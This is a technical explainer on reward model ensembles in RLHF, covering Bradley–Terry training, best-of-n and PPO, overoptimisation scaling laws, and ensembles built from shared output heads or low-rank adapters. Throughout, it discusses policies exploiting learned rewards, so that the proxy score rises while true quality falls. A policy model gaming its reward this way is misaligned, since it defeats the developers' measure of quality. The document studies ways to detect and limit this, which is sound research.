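# Reward model ensembles that share parts of one network

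## Why reward models are ensembled, and what sharing a network saves

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people tend to prefer. Developers of language models need such a network because people cannot read and judge the millions of answers that a model produces in training. They train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model ensemble is a set of scoring functions, called members, that all score the same answer. There is some reason to trust the scores when they are close together, but when they differ widely, at least some of them must be wrong. The simplest ensemble has a separate network for each member, which takes a lot of memory and computation when each network has billions of parameters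 (the numbers adjusted in training). Much of the research therefore concerns ensembles whose members share most of one network.

### From comparisons to a score

The training data are comparisons. A person sees a prompt x with two answers and prefers one of them, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices with scores. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, then

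P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the two rewards means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all the pairs. Confident mistakes add the most to this loss. A pair ranked correctly with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to the sum, while the same pair ranked wrongly by the same gap adds 2.13.

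Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with an output head. The output head is one or a few small layers that turn the network's last representation of the text into the reward. In the simplest case it is linear, with one weight for each coordinate of that representation.

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. This hardly matters with one reward model, but two members of an ensemble can agree on every comparison and still differ by ten points on every answer, which would make the spread of their scores uninformative. Subtracting one overall average from each member's scores does not fully solve this, because a member's scores can also shift by a different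 amount for each prompt without changing any comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, adds a term to each member's loss that penalises (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))². This pushes the average of the two rewards in each pair towards zero, so it also reduces shifts that vary by prompt.

### Optimising a policy against the score

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the policy's weights. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. The usual measure of optimization strength is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of returned answers has moved from the policy's original distribution. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms)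 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. The divergence grows with the logarithm of n, while the computation required grows with n itself. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

The other way changes the policy itself. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, has the policy generate answers, scores them, and updates the weights in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, which becomes

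r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy at the start, and β sets the strength. An answer that has become a hundred times more likely than it was at the start loses 4.6β points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the starting policy.

Many developers now use a relative of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels any offset that depends only on the prompt, even if the reward is the mean of several members' scores. It does not cancel the offset if the reward is the lowest member's score or includes a penalty for spread, so centring matters most for these more cautious methods.

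### Proxy and gold rewards

Optimising a policy hard enough against a learned reward eventually leads to overoptimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Measuring this with people is expensive because it requires fresh human judgments at every level of optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards during optimisation.

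The proxy reward went on climbing. The gold reward climbed, flattened and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves of gold reward fitted two simple forms:

- for best-of-n, d(a − b·d);
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d).

The first is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to the starting quality at d = a/b. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak was later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held for values of n up to 60,000, which is a better test than most fitted curves get. They also found that the KL penalty did not increase the gold reward at a given KL divergence. Its effect resembled stopping the training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

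They acknowledge an obvious weakness in their setting. The gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies, so its errors may be more like the proxies' errors than like people's.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reused this design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion to study how the best achievable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the gain is roughly the square root of either log M or the KL divergence allowed to the policy, whichever is smaller. Optimising past a divergence of about log M therefore brings no further gain and risks lowering the gold reward. In the experiments, the peak gold reward followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992 for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels). Log M fitted almost as well in that case (R² =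 0.990), so the exact form is less certain than the finding that reward grows slowly with M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) only from about 2.5 to 3.6, which is one reason to look for ways to get more out of existing labels.

### Learned scores in 2026

Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now prefer that check to the learned scalar rewards described so far. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rewards from rules or verifiers the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, and says learned reward models are used for open-ended prompts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards as the primary stage and RLHF as a separate, later stage.

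For open-ended prompts, the alternative is to use language models as judges. These are also called generative reward models, and they write an assessment before giving a verdict. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models for hard-to-check tasks with a generative one that works from rubrics, or explicit lists of criteria. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large model, describes a mixture of rules, generative reward models and outcome reward models, which score a finished answer. It credits the outcome models with low variance and efficient training, but says they are susceptible to exploitation by the policy.

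In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter language model. The generative one ranked pairs of answers much better, but most of that advantage disappeared when they used the two as rewards in reinforcement learning. A scalar reward model also needs little compute, since it produces a score in one pass through the network. The generative reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), by contrast, has 235 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning about each pair. Scalar reward models therefore remain useful for their speed, although they are exploitable, and ensembles are an attempt to make them less so while keeping them fast.

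### What several scores can add

Gao and colleagues separate two causes of the gap between proxy and gold, and an ensemble bears on each differently.

The first cause is noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error, both normally distributed. Picking answers with a high proxy reward then partly selects for errors that happen to be high, so the expected gold gain is a fraction of the proxy gain, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, this fraction is one half, and averaging three members with independent errors raises it to three quarters by cutting the error variance to a third. If the three members made identical errors, the fraction would stay at one half. Members that share most of a network will presumably fall somewhere between.

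Noise of this kind can slow the rise of the gold reward, but it cannot make the gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training pairs, so the reward model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Here the spread of the members' scores may be more useful than their average. The members score familiar answers similarly because all of them must fit the same labels. Their scores on unfamiliar answers are much less constrained, and can differ because of random differences in initialisation or data order. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and which more data could remove. Most ensembles are built in the hope that disagreement tracks this uncertainty, but it does not where all the members have learned the same mistake.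 Coste and colleagues used ensembles in this way to limit overoptimisation, with members that were full copies of one network fine-tuned with different random seeds.

With r₁, …, r_k for the members' scores of one answer, the usual ways to combine or summarise them are these:

- **Mean:** m = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of r₁, …, r_k.
- **Standard deviation:** s = √[Σ(r_i − m)² / (k − 1)], the usual measure of disagreement.
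- **Lower confidence bound:** m − c·s, for a constant c that the developer chooses.

A made-up example shows how the mean, the minimum and the lower confidence bound can disagree. Three members give answer A the scores 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and answer B the scores 1.0, 1.4 and 5.1. The mean prefers B, by 2.5 to 2.1, because of one member's high score. The minimum prefers A, by 2.0 to 1.0. The standard deviations are 0.1 and about 2.3, so with c = 1 the lower confidence bound also prefers A, by 2.0 to about 0.2. If the third member's score for B is accurate, the two cautious rules reject the better answer.

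### What members can share, and the bill

The members of an ensemble can be entirely separate models, each with its own network and output head, though all may start from the same pretrained weights. They can also share everything except their output heads. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared both designs with one in between, where each member has its own output head and its own low-rank adapter (LoRA). An adapter keeps a large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so training the adapter changes only the thin matrices.

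Write M for the number of parameters in the network without its output head, L for those in one output head and A for those in one member's adapter. Then k members need

- k(M + L) parameters as full copies,
- M + kL with separate output heads only,
- M + kL + kA with adapters and output heads.

A network with 7 billion parameters might have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so it represents each position in the text by 4,096 numbers. Three full copies (k = 3) have about 21 billion parameters. A linear output head has 4,096 weights and one constant, so three heads on one shared network add about 12,000 parameters to the 7 billion.

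Suppose each member's adapters modify two square matrices in every layer. Each matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. A rank-16 adapter trains one 4,096 × 16 matrix and one 16 × 4,096 matrix, 131,072 parameters in total, instead of training all of those entries. Two matrices in each of 32 layers require 64 such pairs, or 8.4 million parameters per member. Three members need about 25 million, which is under 0.4% of the network.

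| Design, k = 3 | Total parameters | Memory for weights at 16 bits | Full passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 21 billion | 42 GB | 3 |
| Adapters and output heads | 7 billion + 25 million | 14.05 GB | 3 |
| Output heads only | 7 billion + 12,000 | 14 GB | 1 |

Members can also differ in their attention heads, the parallel units inside a layer that move information between positions in the text. Giving each member its own attention weights in one layer of this network would take four square matrices per member, or 67 million parameters, which comes to about 200 million for three members. Members that read from different attention heads already in the network would need no parameters of their own beyond their output heads. In either case, the layers before the members diverge run only once.

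The memory column matters most in PPO, which keeps four large networks loaded: the policy, the frozen starting policy for the KL penalty, a critic that estimates expected reward, and the reward model. If each has 7 billion parameters, their weights take 56 GB at 16 bits. Two more full copies of the reward model raise that to 84 GB, not counting what the optimiser stores. Zhang and colleagues used three ensemble members built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and did not have enough memory to run full copies in PPO, so they report no full-copy result among their PPO win rates on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Memory is less of a problem in best-of-n sampling, because each copy can be loaded in turn to score a stored set of answers.

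Adapters save memory but not computation. An adapter in the first layer changes the input to every later layer, so each member represents the same answer differently and needs its own pass through the network. Running three members therefore takes about three times as much computation as running one, much as it does with full copies. A developer who put adapters only in the last eight of the 32 layers could compute the first 24 once and the last eight three times. This would reduce the computation from 96 layers to 48, but the members would differ in less of the network.

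Output heads, by contrast, all read the same final representation from a single pass. Three linear heads add about 12,000 multiplications per answer to a pass that takes billions. Training also takes less computation if the shared network stays frozen, because a developer can compute each answer's representation once, store it, and train any number of heads on the stored vectors. At 16 bits, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 8 kilobytes, so the vectors for the roughly 62,000 training pairs of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that *RewardUQ* uses, would fit in about 1 GB.

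How much the extra passes lengthen a training run depends on what else the run is doing. A policy generates its answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, whereas a reward model reads a finished answer in one parallel pass, so tripling the scoring need not come close to tripling the length of the run. *POETS* (2026) measured the overhead in a related case, an ensemble of policies that branch from a common trunk, with 16 members unless stated otherwise. Training overhead was 7.7%, and the resources needed to generate answers did not depend on the number of members. Because these members are policies, the figure is only a rough guide to the overhead of a reward model ensemble with a shared network.

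## Building members as separate output heads

Output heads take the least compute to add of any kind of member. To build such an ensemble, a developer chooses a starting network, attaches k output heads, decides whether to keep training the network itself, and trains on comparisons. Each decision affects how much the trained heads differ, and with the simplest choices they hardly differ.

### From a starting network to k heads

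The starting network is a pretrained language model, usually one with some further training. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used a model that its team had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for choosing which answers to label, attached new heads to a finished reward model with 4 billion parameters. A finished reward model is the safer choice if the network will stay frozen, because its representation already separates good answers from bad ones. *RewardUQ* found that frozen designs benefit markedly from starting with one. The drawback is that the heads then depend on training that someone else did, and they can't penalise a flaw that the representation doesn't capture.

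The heads normally take as input the last layer's vector for the final token, z, of length d, because a left-to-right model has processed the whole answer by that point. A linear head computes w·z + b. A multi-layer head adds one or more small hidden layers between z and the output, so it can respond to combinations of features. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. Linear heads have few settings to choose, and there is a theory that predicts their behavior. Small multi-layer heads can learn different functions from different starting weights, which linear heads mostly can't do.

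Freezing the network lets a developer retrain the heads often and with little compute. Melikidze and colleagues retrain them after every batch of 64 prompts. Freezing also keeps the heads independent, because training one head cannot affect another. Training the network along with the heads lets the representation adapt to the preference data, which matters most when the network started as a generic language model. But every head then affects the shared representation. For linear heads, the gradient that reaches the representation is a weighted average of the heads' weight vectors. Two heads' contributions to a feature add up if they give it the same sign and largely cancel if they give it opposite signs. The network therefore learns mainly the features on which the heads already agree.

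A developer can also let members branch off earlier. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats separate output heads as the extreme case of members sharing a trunk and then splitting, with earlier splits requiring more parameters and allowing more diversity.

### Why linear heads on frozen features converge

Take n training pairs and write Δᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻ for the difference between the representations of the preferred and the rejected answer in pair i. The constant b cancels in every comparison, so the Bradley–Terry loss of a linear head is

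L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−w·Δᵢ)).

This is logistic regression on the differences, without an intercept. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the connection to work by Bockenholt in 1988. The gradient is

−(1/n) Σ σ(−w·Δᵢ) Δᵢ,

a weighted sum of the differences, as *ENCORE* (2025), a paper on reward models for safety, also derives. With pᵢ = σ(w·Δᵢ), the matrix of second derivatives is

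(1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ.

No direction has negative curvature under this matrix, so the loss is convex and has no separate valleys in which different heads could settle.

If the differences span all d dimensions, the curvature is positive in every direction, so the loss has at most one minimum. It has exactly one if every weight vector ranks at least one pair wrongly, as is normal with tens of thousands of noisy comparisons and a few thousand features. Every head trained to convergence on these data then reaches that minimum, wherever it started, so an ensemble of ten heads contains ten copies of the same head. With fewer comparisons than features, some weight vector usually ranks every pair correctly. The loss then has no minimum and the weights keep growing, but gradient descent still slowly turns all the heads towards the same direction.

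The heads can stay different only in directions in which the answers in a training pair never differ. The gradient is a sum of the Δᵢ, so gradient descent leaves the weights in those directions at their initial values. In a made-up case with two features, the answers in every training pair differ only in the first. Two heads start at (0.1, 0.5) and (−0.2, −0.5) and converge to (1.2, 0.5) and (1.2, −0.5). Both give 2.4 to an answer with the representation (2, 0), but they give 3.4 and 1.4 to an answer at (2, 2). An ensemble should disagree on the second answer, because it is unlike anything in the training pairs.

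This disagreement between heads is fragile. The 62,000 pairs of UltraFeedback can easily span 4,096 dimensions, and the heads will then agree even about bizarre answers. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights during training, also erases the components that the data leaves untouched. Adam, the usual optimiser, can make them drift because it rescales each coordinate separately. Even where disagreement remains, some of it has no bearing on which answer is better. To the extent that z encodes the prompt separately from the answer, that part is the same for both answers in a pair and cancels in Δ, so the heads keep their random differences there and their disagreement varies from prompt to prompt.

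In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) measured the convergence in image classifiers, where the loss of a linear head is also convex. They trained 32 linear heads for 40 epochs (passes through the data) on the frozen features of a small network. One minus the average absolute cosine between the heads' weight vectors was 0.037, where 0 means that all the vectors lie along one line. They attribute such collapse to gradients that the heads share through the network. Convexity is the better explanation here, because the network was frozen in these runs and no gradient passed through it.

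Adding a penalty that pushes the weight vectors towards right angles then raised the figure to 0.981, but the predictions became only slightly more diverse. In a comparison with ten members, the variance between the predictions of such heads was about 400 times smaller than between those of ten separately trained networks. The penalty had presumably moved the weights apart in directions that have little effect on the output. Comparing the heads' weights is therefore a poor test of diversity.

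### Keeping the heads apart

One remedy is to give each head different data. In the bootstrap, each head trains on n pairs drawn with replacement from the original n, which leaves out about 37% of the pairs and repeats others. A version that suits a shared network draws a random weight for each pair and head from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. *POETS* uses this version to keep its policies distinct. Each head minimises a slightly different loss, so training to convergence no longer leads the heads to the same solution. The spread between heads shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as epistemic uncertainty should, and is widest where the data constrain the weights least. However, resampling adds no spread in directions that the pairs don't constrain at all.

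Stopping training early preserves some of the initial spread between heads. Near the minimum, the gap between two heads along a direction with curvature h is multiplied by 1 − ηh at each step, where η is the learning rate. If ηh is 0.01, 37% of the gap remains after 100 steps and almost none after 1,000. If ηh is 0.00001, 99% remains after 1,000 steps. So the heads agree first where the data are most informative. But the remaining spread also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which developers choose for other reasons.

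A third option, usually called anchoring, is to penalise each head for leaving its own random starting point. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) added such a penalty to a reward model's loss to maintain diversity, and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) applied one to small multi-layer heads on a frozen transformer. With a penalty a‖w − w_init‖², each linear head has its own single minimum, and near it the heads keep a fraction 2a/(h + 2a) of their initial spread along a direction with curvature h. If 2a is 0.01, they keep 9% where h is 0.1 and 91% where h is 0.001. Training for longer does not change these fractions. The initial weights now matter because they set how much the heads will disagree on unfamiliar answers.

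Some designs add a fixed random function, called a prior, to each member's score. The trainable part learns to compensate for the prior on the training data, but this compensation fails away from the data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) attaches 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trainable ones to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. If the prior and the trainable head are both linear and use the same features, their sum is also a linear head and converges to the usual solution, so the prior needs either non-linear layers or features of its own. In Ensemble+, an earlier design described in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024), a separate fixed network supplies the prior's features.

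In all of these methods, the heads still receive the same features. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) argues that members with identical features cannot express uncertainty about which features are relevant, and that they probably converge to similar solutions. Adding a layer to each head does not necessarily help. When Gillis and colleagues gave each head its own small layer, the members' internal activations were nearly identical.

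Gillis and colleagues propose penalising correlations between those activations. In the ten-member comparison, the penalty raised the variance of the predictions from 0.05 to 9.3 thousandths, compared with 22.1 thousandths for separate networks. Yet the added variance made the ensemble on that network worse at recognising unfamiliar images. The probability that it gave a higher uncertainty to an image from a different dataset than to a familiar one was 0.61, compared with 0.68 for the heads with orthogonal weights. With a stronger image network, the penalty raised this probability from 0.89 to 0.91. The advantage disappeared on frozen features from a language model, which is discouraging for reward models, although the study tested only classifiers.

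### The Bayesian linear head

For linear heads there is an alternative to training several and measuring their spread, which is to calculate the spread that infinitely many would have. Start with a Gaussian prior on the weights, with mean zero and variance 1/λ in every direction, and find the single most probable weight vector ŵ given the comparisons. This is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. Then approximate the distribution of plausible weights by a Gaussian centred on ŵ, with covariance H⁻¹, where

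H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI.

This step is known as the Laplace approximation. The reward is ŵ·z and its standard deviation is

u(z) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Drawing many linear heads from this Gaussian and computing the standard deviation of their scores would give the same number. H equals λ along a direction where the comparisons contribute nothing, so with λ = 0.01 a representation of length 1 in that direction has an uncertainty of 10. If the comparisons contribute 100 to H along its direction, the uncertainty is 0.1.

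Anchored heads give a smaller spread than the Bayesian calculation in directions that the data cover well. If the data supply 99% of H along some direction, anchored heads keep 1% of their initial standard deviation there, while the Bayesian calculation keeps 10%, the square root of 1%. This is because anchored heads all fit the same labels, so their spread doesn't reflect the noise in those labels. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, heads with random anchors and suitably perturbed labels match the Bayesian answer exactly, which is a reason to combine anchoring with some form of resampling.

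According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), computing the variance in closed form takes one pass through the network plus a matrix–vector product of order d². For d = 4,096, the product takes about 17 million multiplications, and storing H takes 67 MB at 32-bit precision. The paper also notes that a variance estimated from K normally distributed members has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five members. The same formula gives 100% for three members and 32% for 20. The closed form has no such sampling error.

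*RewardUQ* simplifies H by dropping the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). These factors change whenever ŵ changes, so dropping them lets a developer add new comparisons to H without recomputing the whole sum. Each factor is at most 1/4, so dropping them also at least halves the uncertainty u wherever the data dominate H. A user therefore has to rescale u before reading it as a standard deviation.

Two weaknesses are harder to remove. First, the calculation assumes that the true reward is linear in z. If it is not, more comparisons will keep shrinking u without removing the resulting error. Second, u(z) for a single answer includes uncertainty about the part of z that encodes the prompt, which comparisons hardly constrain. The relevant quantity for choosing between answers z and z′ to the same prompt is √((z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′)), in which that part cancels.

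### Offsets between heads

The Bradley–Terry loss ignores prompt-dependent offsets in the scores, which causes more problems when the heads are trained separately. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) warn in *Helping or Herding?* that the median and minimum of the members' scores are meaningless if the members learn different offsets.

Suppose the second of two heads scores every answer exactly 3 points higher than the first. The standard deviation of the two scores is then 3/√2, or about 2.1, for every answer, although the heads agree on which answers are better and by how much. The minimum always comes from the first head, so the second never affects it.

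An offset can also hide real disagreement. Suppose the first head scores answers A and B at 1 each and the second scores them at 4 and 3, so that only the second ranks B below A. The standard deviation is 2.1 for A and 1.4 for B, so a penalty on spread favours B. Subtracting the offset of 3 from the second head's scores changes the standard deviations to 0 for A and 0.7 for B, which shows that the heads disagree about B.

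The centring term (r⁺ + r⁻)² reduces such offsets during training without acting on the gap between the two rewards. When a prompt has more than two answers, however, the term can work against the correct ordering. If the true rewards are 2, 0 and −2, the better two average 1 and the worse two average −1, but the term pulls both averages toward zero. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore give it a small weight.

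With anchoring included, the loss for K heads in *RewardUQ* is the average over heads of

(1/n) Σ −log σ(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)) + (λ/D)‖θ_k − θ_k,init‖² + (γ/n) Σ (r_k(x, y⁺) + r_k(x, y⁻))².

Here θ_k is the full set of parameters of head k, D is the number of those parameters, λ sets the strength of anchoring (unlike the λ of the Bayesian head), and γ sets the strength of centring. The two added terms partly work against each other. For a linear head, the centring term is quadratic in w along the directions z⁺ + z⁻, which include the prompt directions that the differences z⁺ − z⁻ do not cover. Centring removes the arbitrary spread along those directions, as intended, but the loss remains convex and the heads have even fewer directions in which to differ. Linear heads trained to convergence on the same data with centring but no anchoring will therefore agree almost everywhere.

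There is no standard way to set the two strengths. *RewardUQ* searched λ over 0, 0.1 and 1, and γ over 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and for some starting networks the best run had one of them at zero. That search used validation pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, where anchoring should matter least, so it is weak evidence against using an anchor on a policy's unfamiliar answers. Melikidze and colleagues set γ to 0.01 and start the anchoring coefficient at 1, then let it decay as labels accumulate, on the grounds that large early gradients threaten to collapse the heads. Their formula, as written, does not divide the anchoring penalty by the number of parameters. For a head with 500,000 parameters, the same coefficient would make the penalty 500,000 times stronger than under the *RewardUQ* formula, so anchoring coefficients are not interchangeable between the two.

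*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) also uses the centring term to train a single reward model for mathematical reasoning, and credits it with separating good answers from bad ones more clearly. If an ensemble was trained without this term, a developer can sample several answers to each prompt and subtract each head's average over those answers from its scores before combining them. Best-of-n sampling already produces these answers, but PPO with one answer per prompt would need extra ones.

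### Three heads against three networks

Ahmed and colleagues put three linear heads on one OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (OPT is a family of open language models from 2022), trained the network and heads together, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward in PPO. They compared this with PPO using a single reward model and PPO using an ensemble of three complete 1.3-billion-parameter models. The policy was also a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, and the gold reward model was the 6.7-billion-parameter version. The data came from AlpacaFarm, a simulated RLHF benchmark, with 10,000 preference pairs and noise in 25% of the labels. They ran PPO for 15 epochs, long enough to cause overoptimisation, and averaged each method's results over three seeds.

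With the single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had described. The three heads prevented most of this fall, and their gold reward was similar to the full-copy ensemble's. The heads also needed much less reward model training. Ahmed and colleagues trained each of the three full copies for three epochs and the shared network for one, so the full copies required nine passes through the preference data with a 1.3-billion-parameter network, compared with one for the heads.

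The unequal training makes the comparison harder to interpret. In an appendix, Ahmed and colleagues report that the full-copy ensemble still overoptimised when its members had trained for only one epoch each, so short training cannot be the whole explanation for the heads' success. But it is odd that three heads on one network did better than three separate networks after the same number of epochs. If diversity protected the policy, one would expect the opposite. They suggest, but do not test, that the shared design copes better with features that the preference data leave underdetermined. With three seeds, the result could also be due to chance.

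The evidence has other weaknesses. The paper plots the heads against the single model and against the full-copy ensemble in separate figures because the reward scales differ. It calls results "similar" without giving a numerical margin. The gold model belongs to the same family as the proxies and may share their errors. The paper also suggests that three heads may be best because more might add noise, but all its reported PPO runs use three.

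The curves show even less about diversity. Ahmed and colleagues describe the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with no centring term, so one head may have consistently scored lower than the other two and supplied the minimum nearly every time. In that case the benefit would have come from training three heads together rather than from taking the lowest score. They do not report how often each head was the lowest, or how far apart the scores were. Their calibration plot compares predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies for several ways of combining the heads, but it would look much the same for three identical heads as for three that differed only on unfamiliar answers. They acknowledge that the minimum is technically miscalibrated. A gold reward similar to the full-copy ensemble's does not imply similar disagreement either, since the full copies started from the same fine-tuned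 model and may not have differed much themselves.

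## Building members as low-rank adapters

Separate output heads all use the same representation of an answer, so none of them can use information that the network has discarded. A low-rank adapter changes the layers that compute the representation, so each member can have its own representation of the answer.

### What an adapter changes

Let W be one weight matrix in the network, with d rows and d columns, and let h be its input. The shared network computes Wh. A member with an adapter of rank r computes

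Wh + BAh,

where A has r rows and d columns and B has d rows and r columns. The product Ah extracts r numbers from the input, and B spreads them over the output.

In an example with d = 2 and r = 1, W is the identity matrix, A = (0, 1), and B is a column with entries 0.5 and 0. The input (1, 2) passes through W unchanged. The adapter extracts the second feature, 2, and adds half of it to the first, so the output is (2, 2). Later layers that use only the first feature now respond to the second as well. Without the adapter, those layers would have discarded the second feature, and no output head could have recovered it.

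Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so each member starts with exactly the shared network's representation. The gradient for A is also zero as long as B is, so B changes first and A follows, as *SOS-LoRA* (2026), a paper on combining several adapters in one model, points out. Write G for the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes BA from zero to

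−ηGAᵀA.

Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA restricts this change to the r input directions that A covers. Two members with different random A matrices therefore diverge from the first step, even if their output heads are identical.

Anchoring is a penalty that keeps output heads different by holding each one near its own random starting point. *RewardUQ* applies the same penalty to an ensemble of eight rank-16 adapters. If B starts at zero, the penalty pulls B back towards zero and each member back towards the shared network. It still preserves the random differences between output heads, but it discourages differences between the members' representations, which are the reason for using adapters.

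Adapters save even more memory in training than in use, because the Adam optimiser stores two extra numbers for every parameter it trains. That is 14 billion numbers for a full copy with 7 billion parameters, and about 17 million for an adapter with 8.4 million. Each member still needs its own forward and backward pass. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects to adapter ensembles because they add memory and computation, and the objection about computation is the stronger one. *RewardUQ* used adapters only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required, but used output heads on models with up to 32 billion.

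### Training in two stages

Zhang and colleagues build their adapter ensemble as follows:

1. Attach k output heads to a language model, and train the whole network and all the output heads on part of the preference data.
2. Freeze the network, give each member a new adapter, and train that adapter and the member's output head on the rest of the data.

Their starting Llama model could already follow instructions. The first stage used AlpacaFarm's noisy preference dataset and the second its human preference dataset, with one epoch on each.

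They added the first stage because training only the adapters did not work well. They attribute this to the starting model's lack of training in predicting rewards, which adapters alone could not make up for. They give no figures for the adapter-only version, and results from other groups suggest that the problem is not general. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes no such stage, and its five adapters ranked answers at least as accurately as one fully tuned reward model. *RewardUQ* also trained adapters directly on generic language models, and these adapters did better than methods that keep the representation frozen.

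The first stage also limits diversity, because every member inherits any mistake the network learns in it. The linear output heads end up close to one another, since they are trained together on the same pairs. The members therefore probably enter the second stage as near copies of a single reward model, and only their random A matrices and the second dataset can separate them. Starting from a finished reward model would make the first stage unnecessary, but the members would still share that model's mistakes.

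### Adapters against full copies and output heads

Zhang and colleagues compared the adapters with three full copies, with three output heads on one network, and with a single reward model. They ran best-of-n with ten seeds, choosing among 50, 100 or 200 answers, and PPO with five seeds. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judged how often the resulting answers were better than those of a GPT-3 baseline.

All the ensembles had higher win rates than the single reward model. The full copies and the adapters did best in best-of-n, and the adapters did best in PPO, where full copies needed too much memory.

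They also tested on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations:

| Design | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Output heads only | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters and output heads | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

According to the text, these scores come from the PPO-trained models with the most training steps, but the table includes a row for full copies, which the researchers say they could not run in PPO. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the 4.16 is not reliable evidence that adapters beat full copies in PPO.

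The differences are small in any case. The paper does not define the ± figures in this table, but the shaded areas in its plots are standard errors. If the table uses the same convention, the adapters lead the output heads by 0.15 (standard error about 0.16) and lead the full copies by 0.19 (standard error about 0.18), so neither lead is convincing.

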